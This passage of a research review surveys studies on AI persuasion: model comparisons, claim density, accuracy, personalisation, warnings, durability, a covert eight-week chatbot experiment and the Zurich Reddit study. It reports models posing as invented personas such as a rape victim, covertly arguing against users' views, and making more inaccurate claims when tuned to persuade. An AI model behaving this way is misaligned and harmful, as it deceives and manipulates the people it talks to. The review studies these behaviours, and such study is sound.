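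They would also need the data. The researchers trained the reward model on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants whose opinions they had measured, and collecting that much data again would be expensive. Partly for this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues did not release most transcripts from their comparison of models with experts, since people could use transcripts with measured opinion changes to train persuasive models. A campaign or company that already talks to many people and can see how they respond could collect similar data itself.

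### Differences between companies' models

Chen and colleagues compared models from four companies in two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 Americans in total. They measured persuasion by how many people were on the model's side of an issue, rather than by points on a slider. Claude was the most persuasive on average in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least.

This ranking depended on the prompt. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the instruction that had worked best in the UK study, which was to provide information. The table shows the November results.

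| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. But in August, GPT-4.1 also had a smaller effect with the information prompt (12.7 points) than with the plain prompt (17.1 points). A test that gives every model the same prompt can therefore favour one company's models over another's.

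### Have newer models moved beyond the 2025 results?

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their best evidence is a comparison with campaign videos. In an earlier study with Claude 3.5, they found no significant difference between a chatbot and a video. In August 2025, all four models they tested did better than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, raising support for an immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video.

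The two 2025 experiments also allow comparisons between successive models from the same company. The table shows the results for the minimum wage, the issue with the more precise estimates.

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 pp | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 pp |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 pp | GPT-5: 14.5 pp |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 pp | Gemini 3: 13.6 pp |
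| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 pp | Grok 4: 10.7 pp |

Grok 4 was tested in both August and November, and its result fell by 2 points. The drop may be due to chance or to the change in design. In August, the models argued against a higher minimum wage with every participant, while in November they argued against whatever view the participant held. Relative to Grok 4, the newer models from the other three companies improved by 1.5 to 4.8 points. This suggests some progress, but each figure in the table has a standard error of more than a point.

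Other comparisons gave mixed results. In Anthropic's 2024 study, newer Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments than older ones. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved beliefs further than GPT-4o had, but they were tested in a separate experiment with different participants.

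#### The models that faced the experts

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the most persuasive of the six models that competed with the expert persuaders, ahead of those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. However, Hackenburg and colleagues, who have no such connection, also call Claude Opus 4.6 the consistently best-performing model.

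A version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive model in the UK study. In the new experiments, both Claude models were more persuasive than GPT-4o, which suggests that the best models have improved. But all six models received the information prompt, and if GPT-5.4 responds to it as GPT-5 did, the ranking may understate how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be.

The size of the effects does not show much progress. The models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, compared with 9.4 in the UK study. But the UK average includes small models and poor prompts, so the March 2025 version of GPT-4o is a better comparison. It moved opinions by 11.8 points across all prompts. Across the UK study, the information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, 1.2 more than the average conversation. Adding that difference to GPT-4o's 11.8 gives about 13.0 points for GPT-4o with the information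 prompt. This may be too low, because the prompt helped the March 2025 version more than the older one.

The newer models could explain the remaining gap of about a point, but so could the longer conversations, the debaters' choice of issues or the different control group. A line through the two averages would reflect all these changes as well as any improvement in the models.

To measure progress, researchers would need to include the same older model in every new experiment, with the same prompts and issues, and measure how much more persuasive the newer models are. They would also need to repeat the test often. The experiments with experts ended in May 2026, so they don't cover any model released since then. Dementaviciute and colleagues have tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had it persuade another model rather than people.

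## What makes a model persuasive?

Models seem to persuade mainly by giving people a lot of relevant information quickly. In the UK study of about 77,000 people, the most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect for both models and people. Knowing something about the participant added little. But a short warning beforehand can remove up to half the effect, even though the model argues just as hard, so persuasion also depends a lot on how readily people accept what they read.

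### Eight strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues took most of their eight prompts from research on how people persuade each other.

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
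| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the person's own moral values |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques found in British parliamentary debates |
| Mega | Use any, all or none of the strategies above |
| None | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the plain instruction, which moved them by 8.3. The next-best prompt beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy, although human canvassers have changed attitudes durably through long doorstep conversations. This may be partly because a model that spends its first turns listening has fewer left for arguments. The models may also be bad at these techniques.

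The result counts against theories in which people mostly reject political facts that don't suit their side. But the result has limits, since GPT-5 was less persuasive with the information prompt than with a plain one, and information about an issue did little to get people to sign petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the strategies in the second petition study, how much people felt they had learned correlated at 0.85 with changes in opinion and at −0.16 with signing.

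### Counting claims

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in one conversation. To measure it, the UK team had GPT-4o pick out the claims in about 669,000 messages, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of these messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.77. The interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

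The number of claims tracked persuasion even more closely in the comparison with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average effect of 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, against the logarithm of their average number of claims. This measure accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups (R² = 0.89), and the figure was almost the same among the human groups alone and among the models alone. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the models were no longer significantly more persuasive than people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

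On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 claims to 20 matters as much as going from 20 to 40, so each further claim adds less. The experiment that limited the models to human length and speed fits this pattern. The models went from about 37 claims per conversation to 12. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have reduced their persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

Participants' ratings changed in a similar way. The limited models scored about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants had learned. Ratings of how well participants felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the models seemed more human than they did without the limits.

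### Why the correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues randomised which prompt the model received, but not how many claims it made. We can therefore be confident that the information prompt made the model more persuasive, but not that it did so by increasing the number of claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) reprint the full prompt in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The prompt also included instructions to cite experts, use analogies, address misconceptions and present information "clearly and authoritatively". Any of these might persuade people, and the extra claims might accompany them without contributing to the effect.

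A direct test would assign the same model at random to make, say, 5, 15 or 30 claims, in replies of the same length and tone. Even this would not be perfect, because a model with more claims to fit into the same space has to explain each one less. None of these studies ran such a test, but several of their results show that the number of claims can't be the whole explanation:

- The reward model that picked the best of a dozen replies made Llama 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that explains about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.
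- Judging by how much coaching increased their claims, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 per conversation. The limited models made about 12 and were no more persuasive.
- In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, short replies contained a third fewer claims but showed no sign of a weaker effect.

In the UK study, claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. It was the best single predictor, but the choice of claims and the way the persuader explains them could also matter a lot. The conspiracy experiments provide more direct evidence that facts and reasoning matter, since removing them was the only change that clearly weakened the effect.

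Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims might help. Each claim could move people a little further. A longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people could treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Their data fit all three. If the last explanation is right, a long list of weak arguments would work almost as well as a list of good ones.

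### More persuasive and less accurate

The UK team also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. Of the claims, 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate.

| Comparison | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
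|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025, information prompt instead of others | higher | 62% instead of 78% |
| GPT-4.5 in study 2, information prompt instead of others | higher | 56% instead of 70% |
| GPT-4.5 in study 3, information prompt instead of others | higher | 72% instead of 82% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | 12.5 points lower |
| Llama with the reward model instead of without | +2.3 pp | 2.2 points lower |
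| Llama fine-tuned on persuasive conversations instead of not | no significant change | 4.9 points higher |

GPT-4.5's accuracy with the same prompt differed by 16 points between two studies, so the differences between prompts are more reliable than the accuracy scores themselves. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

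Participants hardly noticed inaccurate claims. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

False claims seem to accompany persuasion rather than cause it. The UK results on fabrication suggested that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, and fine-tuning made Llama more accurate without making it less persuasive.

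However, false claims do seem to contribute to persuasion. In the comparison with experts, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the number of all claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The simplest interpretation is that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. A model that generates as many specific facts as possible may run out of ones it can state reliably and make more errors, and these errors don't make it less persuasive. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

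Some models in the expert comparison were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A company can therefore build a persuasive model that is reasonably truthful, but it can't rely on users to notice when a model isn't.

### Personal data

In 2024, two members of the UK team, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to individual readers. These were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The finding bears on a common fear that a model could use personal data to find the argument that works best on each person. This fear goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy said to have swayed voters in 2016 with targeted messages.

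In the later UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising dialogues. They put the participant's first rating and written explanation into the prompt. They fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information along with the participant's age, education, party and other details. They also gave the same details to the reward model that chose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. None of the methods added more than 1 point.

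Personal data appeared to help much more in the debates with GPT-4 than in the UK study, but the corrected estimate is so imprecise that the true benefit could be just as small. The UK estimate deserves much more weight because it comes from tens of thousands of conversations rather than 300 debates.

There may also be a real difference, because GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument mattered more than it does for a model that can list twenty. There is little evidence from other set-ups. Hölbling and colleagues' 2025 review found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's personality or values can be more persuasive than generic ones, but that large studies have found little advantage over a good generic prompt.

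Personalisation can make a large difference only if different people respond to different arguments. If the best argument for a later pension age is the same for a young Labour voter and a retired Conservative, a model gains nothing from knowing which one it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as evidence that people differ less in which arguments persuade them than advocates of microtargeting assume.

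### Does the model need to understand the listener?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know and want, and to use that to predict or influence what they do. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good persuader needs this ability, using a game in which the persuader has to choose carefully what to reveal.

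In one round, the persuader and a target discuss three proposals for AI policy, A, B and C. Each affects safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target lacks four of the facts and at first prefers C. If the target learns two particular facts, A becomes the best choice, but a target who learns everything will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts for that target and withhold others. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the "hidden" condition it had to ask or infer.

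The persuaders were o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and people from Prolific. In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that answered questions truthfully, gave no other information and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned. In the third, the human targets judged the proposals by their own values.

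| Target | What the target knew and wanted | Success of o3 | Success of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | revealed | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 persuaded the program no more often than a persuader who reveals facts at random, which Moore and colleagues estimate would succeed about 10% of the time. It asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 vs. 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 vs. 2.5). People seem to have found out the program's preferences and then revealed the facts needed to persuade it.

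o3's scattershot approach worked on human targets. In the hidden games of the third experiment, it asked only 0.6 questions and revealed 5.1 facts on average, and it did at least as well as the human persuaders. Across both conditions of that experiment, it succeeded in 66% of games, but the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 12%. People volunteer information that the program did not, and they can change their minds about what they value. In the second experiment, people almost never chose a worse option than the program would have, so they were not simply making mistakes.

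The game supports the view that a model can persuade people by offering plenty of information, without first working out what they think. But understanding the listener may still matter. In the third experiment, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% when it could see the target's views, a far larger gain than personalisation produced in the UK study. Those percentages come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included games they had planned to leave out. The game also rewards knowledge of the target more than an ordinary political conversation does, because a persuader who reveals everything should lose.

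Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed because it plans poorly over several steps or because the program was such an uncooperative partner, so the results don't show that models lack theory of mind in general. Later models may plan better and cope better with such a partner.

### Confident language

Models may also persuade because they sound confident. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* looked for "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", in the quiz conversations. Claude used more of them than the human persuaders did. Participants agreed more often with persuaders who used more of them.

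The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's lead came from each feature of its language. Maximizers accounted for about 1.4 of the 7.9 percentage points (0.7 to 2.7), less than a fifth. The amount of text had a larger estimated share, 4.8 points, but its interval (−1.4 to 10.9) includes zero. As with the claim counts, nobody randomly assigned Claude to sound more or less certain, so maximizers may stand in for something else about its style. DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude and was less persuasive.

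In the comparison with experts, confident language explained none of the models' lead. The models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and their lead was just as large after adjusting for this and two other measures of certainty. A confident tone may matter more in a short quiz chat, where there is little else to judge by, than in a 14-minute conversation full of evidence. Results for warmth are also mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* describes fundraising experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave.

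### Arguing back at a machine

People may resist an argument less when they think it comes from a machine rather than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against the participant's view in every conversation, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

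Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to convince an AI. In pilot studies, participants described AI as having no real opinions, or only fixed ones. When we argue with another person, we come up with reasons for our own side, which help protect our view. Someone who doesn't bother to argue with a chatbot loses that protection.

Boissin and colleagues did not find this advantage in debunking conversations. People who believe a conspiracy theory have usually thought about it a lot and may have objections ready for any opponent, whereas few people have prepared arguments for morning exercise. If this explains the difference, the advantage should be largest on questions people don't care much about, but nobody has tested this directly.

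### Labels and warnings

On 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act began requiring chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to GPT-5.6 Terra, which used the information prompt from the UK study. The conversations covered 60 issues on which persuasion had worked well.

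| What participants saw | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, the chatbot's goal and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without the label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked to one, and 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label. The experiment can't settle whether Tomaino is right, because it had no group that believed it was talking to a human.

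Telling participants that the model was trying to persuade them halved the change in their ratings. These participants looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't get angrier or leave sooner. Since the model's task and prompt were the same for everyone, the difference must come from how people responded. This fits better with the idea that claims persuade people who have no particular reason to question them than with the idea that facts persuade people by themselves. Some participants may also have lowered their second rating to show that a chatbot couldn't manipulate them, which would exaggerate how much knowing the goal protected them.

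A warning may work without mentioning the particular chatbot's goal. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short text before talking with a language model. It explained that such models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The model then argued about housing policy or one of fifteen other political topics.

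On average, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (37% to 59%). However, the average reduction in points was only 2.1, while opinions moved by about 8.4 points without a warning. The two averages weight the topics differently, so dividing them doesn't give the average percentage reduction, but the 48% estimate is still less certain than its interval implies. Telling participants which side the model would argue for did not significantly increase the effect of the general warning. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. This matters because a warning that made people distrust everything a chatbot writes would also lead them to reject accurate information.

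Warnings may work less well when the dispute is about facts. Disclosing the AI's goal had little measurable effect in the conspiracy experiments, though that estimate was imprecise. Warnings may also work less well when a chatbot agrees with the user, because people who hear that they are right have less reason to look for flaws. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels that described this tendency made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on its influence.

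Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect disclosures to become somewhat less effective as people get used to them. A disclosure of the chatbot's goal has to come from whoever runs it, and they may not tell the truth. A general warning avoids that problem because a school, a newspaper or a government can give it without knowing any particular chatbot's goal.

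## Do the effects last, and do they appear outside paid studies?

Most of a conversation's effect on political opinions fades within months. In the UK study of about 77,000 people, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. In the comparison with expert persuaders, about a seventh remained after five to ten months. Outside paid conversations on a set topic, the best evidence comes from an eight-week experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views and hardly changed them. Researchers disagree about whether such results mean that models are less persuasive than paid studies suggest, or only that people seldom give them the chance to persuade.

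### Follow-ups after a week, a month and ten months

To test whether an effect lasts, researchers contact participants again later and repeat the questions. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 argued about legal markets for kidneys and free trade. It appealed to consequences, moral rules, emotions or stories. All four kinds of argument changed attitudes, and most of the changes remained a week later.

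Lin and colleagues also followed up with participants in their American election experiment some weeks later. About a third of the original shift remained, according to PsyPost.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone whom a model or a person had tried to persuade. About 69% of participants in the three policy experiments (2,782 people) rated the same policies again. For half of them, the conversation had taken place at least ten months earlier.

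| What the model argued about | Time since the conversation | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates in the US | several weeks | about a third of the effect |
| UK policies, study of 77,000 people | one month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Conspiracy theories, 2024 study | two months | a reduction in belief of about 20% |
| UK policies, comparison with experts | five to ten months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
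| Donations to Save the Children | about four and a half months | no detectable effect |

The models' remaining effect of 1.9 points has a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3, so anywhere from 3% to 26% of the original effect could have lasted. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The models' lead over them shrank from more than 5 points right after the conversation to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

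The models' partners and the human persuaders' partners returned at the same rate, which suggests that dropout did not distort the comparison. The models' lead also held when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the sample and assumed less favourable answers from people who dropped out.

The political results suggest that opinions move back quickly at first and slowly afterwards. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001), far less than the expert comparison found. But the studies used different models and issues, and nobody has yet followed a single group closely enough to show how the effect fades over time.

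The effect on conspiracy beliefs has lasted better. Linch cites its persistence after two months as one reason to take the 2024 result seriously. Conspiracy beliefs may be slower to return because they depend on facts, though this is only a guess. A person who has learned why the flag on the moon seemed to wave can remember the explanation and will meet few people who argue against it, whereas someone a model persuaded to support a later pension age will keep hearing the case against it from newspapers, politicians and colleagues. The shorter interval may also explain some of the difference, since two months is much less than ten.

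Hackenburg and colleagues thought the models' effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders. A model sends long messages within a second, which leaves the reader less time to think of objections, and earlier research has found that people keep a new opinion longer when they have examined the arguments thoroughly. They found no sign of faster fading at the follow-up, where the models had kept 14% of their effect and the human persuaders 5%. Both estimates are so uncertain, however, that the human persuaders may have kept the larger share.

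In the donation experiment, participants made a new decision about giving about four and a half months later. Those who had talked to Claude gave 1.4 percentage points more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The original gap was 14.7 points, so probably no more than about a third of it remained.

How much it matters that the effect fades depends on the persuader's goal. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor never gives again, and a campaign that reaches voters the evening before an election needs the effect to last only one day. Someone who wants to change a country's views on immigration would have to repeat the conversation, probably several times a year.

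### Were participants only trying to please the researchers?

Hackenburg and colleagues take the effect that remained as evidence that participants weren't just being polite or inattentive. Months later, people have little reason to keep pretending and may not remember which way their opinions were supposed to shift.

The argument is stronger after ten months than after one, when some people may still remember their last answer and want to seem consistent. It also applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. The 11 points that disappeared could have been real changes of mind that wore off as people forgot the arguments, or politeness. A follow-up can't show which, because both would produce the same fall.

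Other results make politeness an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants what the chatbot was trying to achieve, opinions moved half as far. People who wanted to please should have moved further once they knew which answer was wanted. Donors also gave up money they could have kept. Finally, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a model, so a wish to please should have raised both effects by about the same amount, which does not explain the gap between them.

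The problem does not arise if participants don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them. Two experiments have tested models this way, one with paid volunteers and one on strangers who had not agreed to take part.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In November 2026, Kalla published a preregistered field experiment, meaning one that takes place in people's ordinary lives rather than in a survey. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups, and the first two used a chatbot that looked the same to them:

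- The covert group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the view that the participant had held at the start, without revealing that this was its aim.
- The comparison group used the same chatbot without this modification.
- The third group used the unmodified chatbot too, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

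| Treatment | Change in attitude | Change on a question with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The single overt conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. If its effect equals about 11 points on a slider, the covert chatbot's equals about 1.

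If the three groups were equally large, each had about 1,050 people. With groups that size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of up to 0.04 standard deviations between two groups. The covert effect may therefore be zero, and by the same rough calculation it is unlikely to be much more than 0.1. So the experiment was large enough to show that covert persuasion did far less than the overt conversation.

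People in the third group, who were drawn from the same pool, changed their views a lot when a chatbot argued with them openly. The result therefore can't be explained by a policy on which nobody changes their mind, or by unusually stubborn participants.

### Weak arguments or few chances to argue?

A chatbot that waits for a topic can't persuade people who never mention it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, emails and homework might not bring up a given economic policy once in eight weeks. The average effect on the covert group is therefore a product of two numbers:

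average effect = share of participants who raised the topic × average effect on those who did

The average alone does not reveal either number. The table shows which combinations would produce 0.034.

| Share who raised the topic (assumed) | Effect on those who did | Compared with one overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD | about a tenth |
| 50% | 0.068 SD | about a fifth |
| 25% | 0.14 SD | about two fifths |
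| 10% | 0.34 SD | almost the same |

If every participant discussed the policy, the covert chatbot was very weak at persuading. If only one in ten did, it may have been as persuasive as the overt one but had little opportunity to persuade. Counting the conversations about the policy would help distinguish these cases. A further check would be to compare participants who raised the policy in the covert group with those who raised it in the comparison group. The two chatbots behave identically until the topic comes up, so the same kinds of people should raise it with both. This is fairer than comparing participants who raised the topic with those who didn't, because people who talk about economic policy differ from people who don't.

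Even a participant who did raise the topic probably received weaker persuasion. In the overt conversation, the chatbot could spend the whole time arguing its case. A covert chatbot has to fit its argument into the answer to some other request, or the user will notice. An argument from the second week also had six weeks to fade before the end, and follow-ups in paid studies suggest that most of its effect would have gone by then.

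Secrecy probably didn't make the chatbot less persuasive. People resist more when they know the chatbot's goal, so hiding it should have been an advantage in conversations of equal length.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is reasonable for a chatbot that discusses policies only when users ask. But a company that wanted to influence its users could have the chatbot bring up a policy unprompted, which the experiment did not test. That would increase exposure but make the attempt easier to notice.

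One percentage point would also matter if it were real and the chatbot had enough users. Among 100 million people, a million would answer differently. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, similarly argues that even small effects would give a company a lot of power if its AI became the main way people search, shop and read about politics. But it adds that people have often overestimated the influence of new media.

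### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they publicly credit its author. The forum is attractive for studying persuasion because users record successes themselves and nobody pays them to read the arguments.

Researchers from the University of Zurich used anonymous accounts to post replies written by a language model. The recipients did not know that they were arguing with a machine or taking part in an experiment. Some accounts had invented personal histories. Linch recounts that the model wrote as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

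The accounts were more successful at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's real users. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

An account can outrank nearly all other users on such a forum and still fail to persuade most of the time, because most replies there change nobody's mind. The result also can't show how much the invented identities contributed. Claims of personal experience are hard to dispute, and honest commenters can make them only about their own lives.

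Linch compares the result with a test by OpenAI, in which GPT-4o wrote arguments like those on the forum and ranked at about the 78th percentile when paid raters judged their quality. Linch sees the gap as a sign that ordinary tests underestimate what models can do. That may be right, but the gap could instead exist because the OpenAI raters judged how good an argument was, while the Reddit users reported whether it had changed their own view.

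Participants in the paid studies of deception accepted a general warning, could leave, and learned the truth before they went home. The Reddit users had no chance to consent or refuse, and some of them replied to what they believed was another person's account of sexual violence or racism. The Reddit experiment also damaged some of the trust that such a forum needs, because its users had come to argue with other people.

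Linch calls the study unethical but thinks its lack of restraint makes it more realistic, because anyone who uses a model for harmful persuasion will lie too. This is true of the persuader, but the audience was less typical. Unlike most people a propagandist wants to reach, users of r/changemyview have asked strangers to argue with them and have promised to consider changing their minds. The experiment suggests that models can persuade people outside paid studies when those people want to hear an argument, which fits with the large effect of Kalla's overt conversation.

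### Who will talk politics with a model?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paid studies measure acceptance, because their participants have already agreed to read what the model writes and would lose their fee if they left at the start.

The few figures on people's willingness to engage with AI persuasion are low. According to 虎嗅网, which summarises a news feature in the journal *Science*, only 73 of about 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Such figures can vary a lot with how researchers reach people, and someone who ignores an invitation may be busy rather than unwilling to talk to a machine.

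CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that tried the same thing with real voters, using chatbots to exchange text messages with them before the November 2026 midterm elections. The campaign approves the chatbot's material and instructs it how to talk to people. The software can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate, Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a strongly Republican district of West Virginia, described himself as "pretty against AI" and had proposed limits on new data centres. But he used the chatbots because they let a small campaign listen to more voters.

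According to Tadepalli, one campaign found that 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to the chatbot. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters texted.

These numbers are small, but many people ignore all political texts. To show that voters were avoiding a machine, the campaign would have needed to send the same texts from human volunteers and compare the replies. An hour is also more time than a chatbot may need, since the models took a median of 14 minutes to out-persuade champion debaters. Some of the other voters who replied may have stayed long enough for the chatbot to make its case.

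Who replies to the chatbot may matter more than how many people reply. If mostly supporters reply, the chatbot can change few minds, but it could still ask them to vote or volunteer. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures also came mostly from people who already agreed.

AI outreach may turn some voters against the campaigns that use it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies require participants to interact with the AI and so ignore whether people consider the practice legitimate. In their experiment in the US and the UK, people judged outreach more harshly if it tried to persuade, and also if it used AI. A campaign that texts 10,000 people and gets 170 replies should therefore also consider what the other 9,830 think of being contacted.

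Chatbots may be a good investment even when response rates are low. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the estimate that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than traditional methods already includes the cost of reaching people. The cost advantage would shrink if fewer people replied than the researchers assumed.

### Does a lack of visible influence mean a lack of ability?

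Tadepalli argues that if models were as persuasive as the paid studies suggest, we should be able to see the results by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Instead, he finds almost nothing. His evidence comes from the midterms and from propaganda on social media:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans. Republicans then did about four points worse in key races than polls had predicted, when successful persuasion should have produced a late swing towards them.
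- OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many wrote replies to their own posts because nobody else did.
- Hundreds of fake accounts argued that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they convinced anyone.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. He allows for notable exceptions and says the true level is surprisingly hard to know.

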